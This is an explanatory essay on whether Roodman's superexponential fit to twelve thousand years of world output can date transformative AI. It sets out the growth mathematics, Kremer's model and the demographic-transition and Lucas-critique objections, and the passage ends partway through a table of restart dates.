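# Can a curve fitted to long-run economic growth date the arrival of transformative AI?

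## Long-run growth, accelerating curves and the dates they imply

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists have estimated it for the past 12,000 years, and in those estimates the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. A short equation fits that pattern fairly well, but extended forward it gives infinite output around the middle of this century. That is impossible, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) read it as a hint that growth may soon speed up again, with AI as the cause. Others answer that a curve fitted to past data doesn't show what causes growth, so it cannot date a future change.

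### Twelve thousand years of output

There are two ways to calculate GWP, which give roughly the same total because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. One adds up the value of everything produced. The other multiplies the number of people by their average income. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) also sets out this second method. Historians of the distant past depend on it because nobody recorded total output in the Bronze Age, but scholars can roughly estimate how many people were alive.

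David Roodman compiled the series at the centre of the debate while at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The series, presented in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each living on $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. World output therefore starts at $1.6 billion a year, and it reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

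Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so a bigger economy mostly meant more people. In 1820 roughly a billion people were alive, and output was about $700 per person. Population had grown some 250-fold since 10,000 BCE, while income per person had less than doubled. After 1820 output per person grew faster than population, rising about thirteenfold while population rose seven- or eightfold.

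Growth also sped up. Davidson reports that ten thousand years ago, GWP took around 3,000 years to double. As late as 1700 a doubling still took centuries, but since 1900 it has taken 20 to 30 years. In the longer study behind that post, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson uses Roodman's series to date when annual growth first passed 0.03% (5000 BCE), 0.3% (1400) and 3% (shortly after 1900).

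The early figures are uncertain because each is a population estimate multiplied by an assumed income. Davidson acknowledges that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. The recent figures are much more reliable, and they show no acceleration. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

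### Exponential and superexponential growth

Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially, and every doubling takes as long as the last. In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. People often say "exponential" when they mean only "fast", which hides the difference.

One equation covers both cases:

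g = s · y^B

Here y is output, g is its annual growth rate, s is a constant that sets the scale, and B is the growth exponent. If B is zero, y^B equals 1 and the economy grows exponentially at rate s, whatever its size. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. When B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. This case is called hyperbolic growth, though some writers use that name for any B above zero. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the equation's first use on long-run data to a 1960 article about world population.

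The equation fixes how long the curve has left to run. A growth rate of g means that output rises by g·y a year, so

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B).

It helps to follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule its rate of change is −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt, and putting in the line above leaves −s·B. That is a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero. From a starting output y₀ it gets there after y₀^(−B) / (s·B) years. Since s·y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, g, this becomes

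time left = 1 / (B · g).

When y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. The year in which that happens is the singularity date.

An invented economy with B = 0.5 and growth of 5% a year would reach infinite output in 1 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 40 years. Its growth rate doubles each time output quadruples, because 4^0.5 = 2. The first quadrupling takes 20 years, the next 10, the one after that 5, and the infinite series adds up to 40 years. If growth stayed at 5%, output would be only about 7.4 times its starting level by then.

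| Years from now | Growth rate, B = 0.5 | Output, B = 0.5 (start = 1) | Output at a constant 5% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 35 | 40% | 64 | 5.8 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 |

For the first 20 years, an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell the two economies apart. Nearly all of the divergence between them happens in the last ten years.

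The date is also sensitive to both inputs. Halving B doubles the wait to 80 years. If B stays at 0.5 but the starting growth rate is the 3.1% expected for 2026, infinity is about 65 years off. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive B, however small, still produces a singularity; a small B only postpones it. Some other superexponential equations avoid one. Roodman mentions a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee whose solutions can grow ever faster without ever becoming infinite. Acceleration alone therefore does not require a singularity, which here comes from the choice of a power of y.

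Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to population and economic data and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They treat such singularities as idealisations that signal a change of regime. On that reading, the singularity date is roughly when the old growth pattern must end, but what will replace it remains an open question.

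If the time left is 1/(B·g), each tenfold rise in the growth rate should take a tenth as long as the one before. By Davidson's dates, the rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500, which is close to that ratio. The next rise, to 30%, should then have taken about 50 years and finished in the mid-twentieth century. Instead, world growth has averaged about 3% since 1900.

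### Where AI comes in

This literature usually defines explosive growth as GWP growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, the world economy would double every two to three years. Davidson illustrates the speed with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. In the invented economy above, growth crosses the threshold after about 33 years, nearly seven years before the singularity. Economists disagree widely about whether AI could bring growth anywhere near this fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast those who find it plausible with Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

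In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something milder, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, so Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to correct them. On six measures of human power and well-being, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and both world wars. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, later defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year. A forecast that growth will stay near 3% until 2100 rules out transformative AI this century under Cotra's definition, but not necessarily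 under Karnofsky's, because AI might remake society without such a clear effect on GWP.

On one prominent account, growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies grow richer. Before the transition, extra output supported a larger population. In the richer countries this ended around 1880, by Davidson's dating, and extra output has since raised incomes instead. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman wrote in 2020 that it had since fallen by half.

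Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, combines these pieces into an argument in *The "most important century" blog post series*, on the blog Cold Takes. For most of history, more resources meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more resources, so growth sped up. The demographic transition broke this loop. AI that could automate scientific and technological work would restore it, because extra resources would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. *The Duplicator* illustrates this with an imaginary machine that copies people. Cheap copies of capable minds would be enough to make growth accelerate again. Karnofsky also argues that the present pace can't be permanent. At 2% a year, he calculates in *This Can't Go On*, the economy would be so large in 8,200 years that every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the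 size of today's. The argument concludes that acceleration has happened before and that AI is the likeliest way for it to resume. Karnofsky cites Roodman's extrapolation to show that an explosion this century would fit the long trend, but he bases his estimate of AI's timing mainly on other evidence, such as the computing power needed to train models as large as a human brain and surveys of AI researchers.

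### Fits, models, projections and forecasts

Much of the disagreement is about whether the growth curve is a descriptive fit or a causal model. A descriptive fit is an equation chosen because it matches past data, whatever produced them. Suppose a cook reads the temperature of a kettle every ten seconds and draws a line through the readings. The cook can probably use the line to predict when the water will boil, but extending it would put the water at 130°C a minute later. A causal model describes what produces the change, which here includes the power of the heating element, the amount of water, and the fact that water turns to steam at its boiling point. With such a model, the cook can work out what would happen with twice as much water and why the temperature stops at 100°C. The line and the model agree until the water boils, so the cook can't tell from the earlier readings alone that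 the line is about to fail.

The same contrast came up in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, took a hump-shaped curve from the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to American data and projected the rest. Critics objected that the method did not model how the virus spread from person to person. Roodman raises the case because the growth curve is open to the same objection, but he argues that the curve's links to standard growth theory weaken it.

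A projection is a statement of what will follow if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast is an unconditional statement of what will happen or how probable it is. For example, a driver who says "at this speed we'd be there by six" is making a projection, but one who says "we'll be there about seven, there's always a queue at the bridge" is making a forecast.

Nathan Keyfitz's *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984) describes how demographers came to distinguish projections from forecasts. Birth rates rose in the 1940s, contrary to all official expectations, and this embarrassed the statistical agencies. They could not stop publishing figures that everyone wanted, so they began to call them projections, meaning only that they followed from stated assumptions. This shielded the agencies from blame. Users kept treating the numbers as forecasts because they thought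 a census bureau was unlikely to publish assumptions it considered unreasonable. Keyfitz calls the arrangement a useful fiction.

Singularity dates can also be mistaken for forecasts. Roodman's fitted model has a median explosion year of 2047, which is a projection that output would become infinite around then if gross world product kept following the fitted equation. A forecast also requires a judgement of how likely gross world product is to keep following that equation. Dating transformative AI requires the further claim that AI is what will make growth speed up.

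## The case for reading the fitted curve as evidence about the future

A fitted equation is easier to trust about the future if there is a known reason for its shape. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the curve has its shape because more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land support more people. Roodman later fitted the curve to output instead of population, allowed for chance events, and showed that standard growth theory can produce the same kind of equation.

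### More people, more ideas

Kremer's simplest model rests on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, however many other people there are. A better plough also takes the same effort to invent whether ten farmers copy it or a million. Doubling the population therefore doubles the rate of invention, and everyone can use every invention.

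Write P for population and A for the level of technology. On a fixed amount of land, output is A · P^w, where w is less than 1 because each extra pair of hands adds less than the last. Output per person is then A · P^(w−1), which falls as P rises. If population always grows until output per person is back at a subsistence level m, then

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−w)).

Population grows 1/(1−w) times as fast as technology. Kremer puts 1 − w at about a third, which makes the exponent about 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

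By the second assumption, technology grows at the rate c · P, where c measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

population growth rate = c · P / (1−w).

This is the equation g = s · y^B with population in place of output and B equal to 1. The exponent follows from the assumptions, before any fitting.

Kremer's estimates show population growth speeding up over the long run. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Under the Malthusian assumption, it would have grown exponentially, at a constant rate, if technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population. Across the whole series, growth rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people, though critics dispute how much that regression proves.

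One objection to Kremer's argument is that populous countries are often poor and rich ones often small. Kremer answers that ideas spread between countries. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it uses technology from all over the world, so the relevant population is the world's.

Ideas may also get harder to find. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, so that technology grows at the rate c · P/A. Since A is proportional to P^(1−w), the population growth rate is proportional to P^w, or roughly P^(2/3). This lowers B from 1 to about two-thirds, but growth still accelerates.

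Kremer's fuller model does not end in a singularity. Populations can only grow so fast, so technology eventually outpaces them and incomes rise well above subsistence. Population growth then slows in a demographic transition. For plausible parameter values, population, technology and income all end up growing at steady rates. The fall in population growth since 1968 is therefore not evidence against the mechanism, but the mechanism alone gives no reason to expect infinite output this century.

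### Five regions that lost contact

For most of history, population and technology rose together, so it is hard to tell from world totals which caused the other to grow. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea flooded land bridges and left five regions with almost no contact with one another: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island near Tasmania. If people in each region began with similar tools and at similar densities, the larger regions had more inventors from the start and should have advanced faster technologically.

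| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500 the regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians, by Kremer's account, lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions still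 inhabited falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

This is better evidence than the world totals because it compares separate histories, but it is still a single ranking of five places. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

The densities fit less well than the ranking. Kremer set the model to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500 and calculated the densities it implied elsewhere. For mainland Australia it gave 0.034 people per square kilometre, close to the estimate, but for the Americas it gave 0.056, about a sixth of the estimate. The model also required the effect of ideas on population growth to be about six times as strong as in the world series. Kremer suggests that errors in the ancient population figures explain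 part of the gap, and acknowledges that the simple model may also be wrong.

### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman chose output over population as the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His model gives a median singularity year of 2047 when fitted to output and 2175 when fitted to population, because population growth has slowed more than output growth.

The usual way to fit a growth curve is to draw a smooth line through the data and treat each point's distance from the line as a separate error. But a plague that kills a third of a continent leaves a smaller economy, and if smaller economies grow more slowly, the damage lasts for centuries. Roodman's model lets each shock feed into later growth in this way. Informally, it is

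growth rate = s · y^B + δ + shock.

The first term is the accelerating term described earlier. The constant δ represents steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills, and its fitted value is very close to zero. The shock is a new random draw at every instant, so a run of positive shocks makes the economy larger, and it then tends to grow faster.

Roodman solved the equation with stochastic calculus, the mathematics used to price stock options. He again followed y^(−B), but shocks now make it fluctuate as it falls to zero. If the shocks grow with output in one particular way, an exact formula gives the probability of each later value. Roodman assumed that they do, mainly because the formula is convenient, and concedes that the assumption may misstate how random economic history has been.

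The formula gives the probability of each observation based on the one before it. Roodman searched for the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made the whole sequence most probable. The preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives less weight to the older ones. In that fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by a little under half each time the economy doubles in size.

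In Roodman's fitted model, the median singularity date is 2047 when the projection starts from actual output in 2019. The 95% range for that median is 16 years either side. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

A rough hand calculation reproduces the date. With output y at $73,640 billion in 2019, y^(−B) was about 0.00206. In the fitted model, it falls by an average of 0.000072 a year, so it reaches zero in about 28 years, around 2047.

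Roodman's model makes explosion nearly certain because output can avoid it only if bad shocks shrink the economy so far that steady losses outweigh growth. By his estimates, output would have to fall to around $69 million a year, about a millionth of today's level. Both the 1 in 10^69 odds of avoiding explosion and the 16-year range assume that the equation is right.

The fitted equation implies that an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow at about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. With the same B and the 3.1% growth expected for 2026, the formula 1/(B · g) puts the singularity about 58 years away, which moves the date to the 2080s.

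The choice of data matters as well:

| Data | B | Median singularity year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers decade-by-decade figures because annual ones include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which may make the estimate of B too low. The preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE partly because ideas probably spread very differently before language developed, about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Both reasons are sensible, but Roodman describes the preference as mild. Using annual figures instead makes the date 26 years later.

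Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date the curve projects. Roodman cut all the output estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, which reduced the oldest by more than 60%, and the date moved only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043.

### Histories that did not happen

A model that includes chance can generate alternative histories. Roodman ran 20 of them, starting from the actual level of output in 10,000 BCE. All 20 have setbacks, which Roodman likens to the Black Death, and in all of them the economy tends to grow faster as it gets larger. In one, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, perhaps because somebody invented the wheel a thousand years early and other inventions followed from it. In others, it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

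Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories, varying the fitted values slightly each time. Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, although it grew unusually fast in the nineteenth century and unusually slowly in recent decades.

In these simulations growth normally accelerates, but the timing depends largely on chance. When the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. The estimate is far more precise when they start in 2019, because the economy is already so large that the fitted curve leaves little time for chance to shift the date.

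The model performs poorly over a much longer span. Roodman also fitted it to data starting a million years ago, when output was perhaps $50 million a year, and simulated 99 histories from that point. In 98 of them humanity never took off. One possible explanation is that our ancestors were that lucky, and only a species that did take off could be here to study the question. The other, which Roodman takes seriously, is that the model leaves out too much. For example, it has no Malthusian pressure holding income near subsistence, and it uses the same fitted values before and after the evolution of language.

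### The growth theory behind the equation

Roodman answers the charge of mere curve fitting by arguing that the equation is a special case of models economists have taught since the 1950s.

Those models, associated mainly with Robert Solow, treat the economy as a factory that turns labour, machines, skills and technology into output. People consume part of the output and reinvest the rest. "Technology" here means know-how, such as the instructions for making a phone rather than the phone itself. In Solow's version, reinvestment adds machines and skills, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. This limits the economy to steady growth.

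Roodman points out that this steadiness is an assumption. Richer societies usually spend more on research, so over the long run technology should depend on output, as the stock of machines does. For most of history, population also depended on output. When output feeds back into every input, the model almost never settles into steady growth.

Roodman shows why with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles what the economy produces from those inputs, so output rises to four units a year.

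The second generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains four units and rises from 2 to 6. Because both inputs have tripled, output grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36. The table extends the calculation by one generation and adds an economy in which technology never improves.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
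| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles each generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output first quadruples, then grows ninefold, then 49-fold.

The example leaves out the possibility that research gets harder as technology advances, which Roodman's fuller model includes. Using methods from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on US data for 1930–2015, Roodman estimates that each time technology doubles, a given amount of research spending adds only about an eighth as much as before. With his illustrative values for the other inputs, that decline would not prevent an explosion, because the amount added would have to fall to about 1/512 with each doubling to do so.

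That margin depends heavily on population. If population grows independently of output, Roodman's condition for explosion fails once each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research to about a third of its previous level. The American estimate is well past that point. So this theory supports renewed acceleration mainly if something can take the place of a population that grows with output, as AI workers would in Karnofsky's argument.

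Roodman also shows that when such an economy approaches an explosion, its inputs take off together and each comes to follow the simple equation fitted to world output. But the theory doesn't supply a date, and the year 2047 comes entirely from the fit. In simulations, an economy that began with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills exploded around 1800, while one that began with 0.03107 units of each declined for good.

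Roodman thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries is now the harder thing to explain. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that it ultimately comes from population growth. Yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7%. Without a good theory of steady growth, Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the present stability is only a pause of a century or so. This is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as a law, but a much weaker reason to expect the pause to end soon, since a pattern can last whether or not economists can explain it.

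### Explosion or collapse

Solow once joked about the difference between a quantity that passes every limit eventually and one that does so "before Christmas". Roodman denies that predicting an impossible infinity discredits accelerating models in general.

To show why, Roodman added natural resources to the simulated economy. They start out plentiful and sunlight slowly renews them, but production uses them up. At first resources gradually build up, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then the fast-growing economy depletes them faster than they recover, and output falls to almost nothing.

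Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. It assumes that each unit of output always does the same damage, but people might switch to cleaner energy or restore what they have used. Still, it shows that a model can reproduce thousands of years of accelerating growth without ending in infinite output.

Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, but he draws the wider lesson that the world economy is unstable and might spike, plunge, or do some of each. On that reading, a singularity date around 2047 is a hint of upheaval by mid-century, and AI is only one possible cause.

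### The outside view

An economist forecasting this century's growth would normally start from present conditions. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. The richest countries grow steadily, and poorer ones will slow as they catch up. Roodman accepts that this reasoning implies world growth of at most 2.5% a year. He calls it a reasonable "inside view", a forecast built from the details of the case.

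The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they also take an outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen might add up the jobs and expect to finish in six weeks. If their neighbours' kitchens all took three months, they should probably allow longer, even if they can't see what will go wrong.

Roodman offers the curve as an outside view of world growth. Hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and a forecaster who looked only at current conditions would have missed both. Roodman thinks that assuming the old pattern has ended for good makes an exception for the present, which needs a justification. The curve is useful because it prompts forecasters to re-examine their assumptions, even if it does not override the conventional forecast.

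But the comparison with kitchens makes the curve look like better evidence than it is. The neighbours' kitchens are many separate cases, whereas the curve's 35 data points are successive moments in the single history of the world economy. Roodman has also acknowledged that rival growth curves can be called outside views, so that label can't be used to choose between them.

### A small weight and a fat tail

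Roodman also makes an argument that requires much less confidence in the curve. Mixing even a little of the accelerating model into a conventional forecast gives it a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become too probable to ignore.

Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that output will grow by 2.5% a year for 40 years, ending up 2.7 times as large as it is today. The forecaster gives the other 1% to the accelerating curve, but replaces its infinite output with an arbitrary ceiling of 1,000 times today's output. The median forecast is still 2.7 times today's output, but the average is almost 13 times. Without the ceiling, the average would be infinite, however small the weight on the curve.

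That average is a poor guide to what will happen because it depends almost entirely on the ceiling. The change in the chance of explosive growth is more useful. If the forecaster had previously put the chance of explosive growth within 40 years at 1 in 10,000, giving the curve a 1% weight raises it about a hundredfold, to about 1%. That could matter a great deal to somebody deciding whether to prepare for very rapid change. The chance is still small, though, and it comes from the forecaster's own judgement of how likely the world economy is to return to the curve.

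## The objection that a summary of the past cannot date a future transition

The curve deserves less weight if the process that produced it has ended. Davidson thinks the demographic transition ended that process in the richer countries more than a century ago, and that we can't use a curve fitted to it to predict when a similar process will begin. People who use the curve have already conceded part of this argument.

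### What the curve's users concede

Roodman grants that history need not repeat itself, so the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. Technological progress may have a limit. The first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 took place half a century before Roodman wrote in 2020, and aeronautics advanced much further in the half-century before those events than in the half-century after them.

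Roodman also acknowledges that the error estimates leave out structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equation itself is right. The range of 16 years either side of 2047 therefore doesn't account for the chance that growth no longer follows the curve, and the fit provides no way to calculate how much wider the range should be.

People also adjust to new circumstances, sometimes in advance. Roodman's larger model lets the amounts of labour, capital and technology vary, but it fixes the parameters that govern them, such as how much environmental harm each unit of output does. In the technical paper, Roodman notes that fixed parameters may be a minor problem in a model that settles into steady growth, but are a bigger one in a model that diverges. An economy that grows explosively soon moves outside the conditions in which anyone could have measured those parameters.

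The infinities come partly from the use of calculus, which treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that each spread around the world at once. Real inventions take time to spread, and those delays are enough to prevent infinite output, though output could still become enormous. Roodman suggests that the approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.

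For these reasons Roodman treats the infinities as "stimulants to our imaginations." The main conclusion is that if the patterns of long-term history continue, some sort of economic explosion will happen again, most plausibly through AI. This is a projection in the sense used earlier. The objection is that those patterns no longer hold.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers what would happen to the "most important century" argument if the growth history behind it were wrong. Karnofsky calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data, and is far from confident about it. If better data undermined the fit, Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing. Karnofsky guesses that a good replacement would still give explosive growth a good chance this century, because the main rival account, which divides history into a few distinct phases of growth,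 also allows a jump to a faster phase.

Karnofsky's case that AI could cause explosive growth comes mainly from economic theory. As he reads the literature, most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. The long-run data only make that more believable. He therefore expects that the conclusions would still look "about right" without the accelerating curve, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI could transform growth, but it does not support a date read off the curve.

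### The broken loop

Davidson examined Roodman's model in 2021 while working on the longer study of explosive growth. At first Davidson was inclined to trust it more than standard forecasts, because it tries to explain technological progress and uses far more history. Davidson later changed position, because other growth models could explain both the early acceleration and the steadier growth since 1900. The argument that came out of this has four premises and a conclusion:

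1. Over the long run, growth accelerated because extra output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output.
2. The demographic transition broke this loop, so extra output no longer leads to extra people.
3. Advanced AI might restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas.
4. The fitted curve assumes that the loop is running.
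5. Therefore the curve cannot reliably show when the loop will start running again, and so it cannot date the arrival of advanced AI.

Davidson calls a population "output-bottlenecked" if it grows whenever the economy can support more people. An example is a farming village that has more surviving children after every run of good harvests. The term doesn't apply to a modern city where incomes double and couples still have one or two children.

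"Broke" here means that population stopped responding to output in the old way, though it has grown several-fold since then. Roodman cites figures that support this claim. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, even though the world had become much richer.

Premise 4 is less obvious, because the fitted equation contains only output, not population. Davidson accepts it because Roodman justifies the equation as a simplified form of a model with several inputs, in which output raises population. Growth could in principle accelerate with a fixed population, if better technology made further improvements easy enough. But an economy like that should have kept accelerating through the past hundred years, and the real one did not.

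A snowball that has stopped on a ledge is in a similar position. Someone who measured it on the way down could estimate how fast it would grow if it started rolling again, but the measurements would not help predict when someone will push it.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made much the same argument in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled* (2019), and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander also explains why industrial machinery didn't keep the acceleration going. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, so machines partly made up for the people who were never born, but a tractor can't invent things. Rich societies could send more people to college, but they had lost what Alexander calls a "surefire way to convert money into researchers". AI might provide one, even if it were not much smarter than people.

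Alexander calls the piece very speculative, and dates the end of the acceleration to around 1900 in Britain and 1960 worldwide. Davidson's earlier date of 1880 is for the start of the demographic transition in the richer countries, which went through it first. The difference matters little for the argument, because on either account the loop had stopped decades before Roodman's projection begins.

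### The Lucas critique

Economists met a related problem in the 1970s. Governments were comparing policies with large statistical models of the economy, which included the Phillips curve, a tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher. In simulations, a government could keep unemployment down for good by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations were worthless as a guide to policy, however well the models fitted the past.

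Lucas explains the trade-off with sellers who know the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When a potter's prices rise, the cause may be that more people want pots, in which case it pays to make more. It may also be that all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. The potter can't yet tell which, so makes a few more pots. Across the whole economy, output therefore rises above its trend when inflation is higher than people expected:

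output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where k measures how strongly sellers respond.

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everybody expects 2%. In a year when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a reliable relation between inflation and output. The government sees the plot and aims for 4% inflation every year. Soon everybody expects 4%, so inflation no longer exceeds expectations and output returns to trend. The relation in the data was real, but it depended on people expecting 2%, and the new policy changed what they expected.

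Lucas argued that the equations in such models describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect. A change of policy alters expectations, and so alters the decisions and the equations that describe them. A model can therefore fit the past closely and still be wrong about what a new policy will do.

Lucas largely exempted short-term forecasting from his criticism, since these models did it well. Forecasters achieved this partly by departing from textbook methods. They kept re-estimating their equations, corrected them for recent errors, and rarely used data from before 1947, even though annual figures back to 1929 were readily available. Ignoring old data makes sense only if the true relations drift over time, so that old observations become misleading. But drift builds up, so a model that predicts the next few quarters well may have no accuracy over the long run. Lucas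 warned that longer-term forecasts which ignored the causes of drift would contain large, unpredictable errors.

Roodman's curve is open to this objection because it uses one set of parameters for 12,000 years and then projects them several decades ahead. Roodman gives the oldest observations less weight because they are uncertain, not because the process might have changed since.

Lucas's own argument, however, applies only loosely to millennia of growth. It concerns governments that change a policy and people who adjust to it. In 3000 BCE, no government had a policy for gross world product, and farmers did not base the size of their families on forecasts of it. Lucas also notes that economic relationships can drift for reasons unrelated to expectations, such as technological change. The invention of AI that could do research would be such a change.

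The objection applies best to the demographic transition. People decide how many children to have, and economic growth seems to have changed how they decide. Roodman follows an explanation by the economist Oded Galor, in which better technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If that is right, growth changed the behaviour that had been making growth accelerate. After a plague, by contrast, the survivors may go on having as many children as they can feed, so the old relation between output and population can return.

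Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect that a fitted relation may shift, but the evidence for whether this one did, and by how much, comes from the records of births and output. The argument also applies to the steady growth of the past century, which depended on human behaviour too, including the decision to train ever more researchers. Somebody who rejects the accelerating curve on these grounds therefore can't simply assume that 2% or 3% growth will continue.

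### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the objection is that the curve provides no evidence about dates. The weak version is that the curve shows that growth can accelerate, and roughly by how much, but the date has to come from other evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo reached something close to the weak version after working out what date the curve implies. In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* (2020), Kokotajlo measured Roodman's chart with a ruler and found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040. That pace meets Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so the chart implies an arrival around 2037. Kokotajlo advises against using the curve to predict transformative AI because models such as Cotra's draw on more relevant information, but still considers it useful for answering people who say that transformative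 AI would be unprecedented or who consider it very unlikely from the outset.

The strong version of the objection is easier to judge if we split the date of an explosion into the date when the loop restarts and the time from then until output explodes. Roodman's fitted values give an estimate of the second part. The table ignores chance events and assumes that output grows by 3% a year until the restart, then follows the fitted curve.

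| Loop restarts in | Output at restart (2019 = 1) | Years from restart to singularity | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 28 | 2047 |
| 2039 | 1.8 | 20 | 2059 |
| 2059 | 3.3 | 15 | 2074 |
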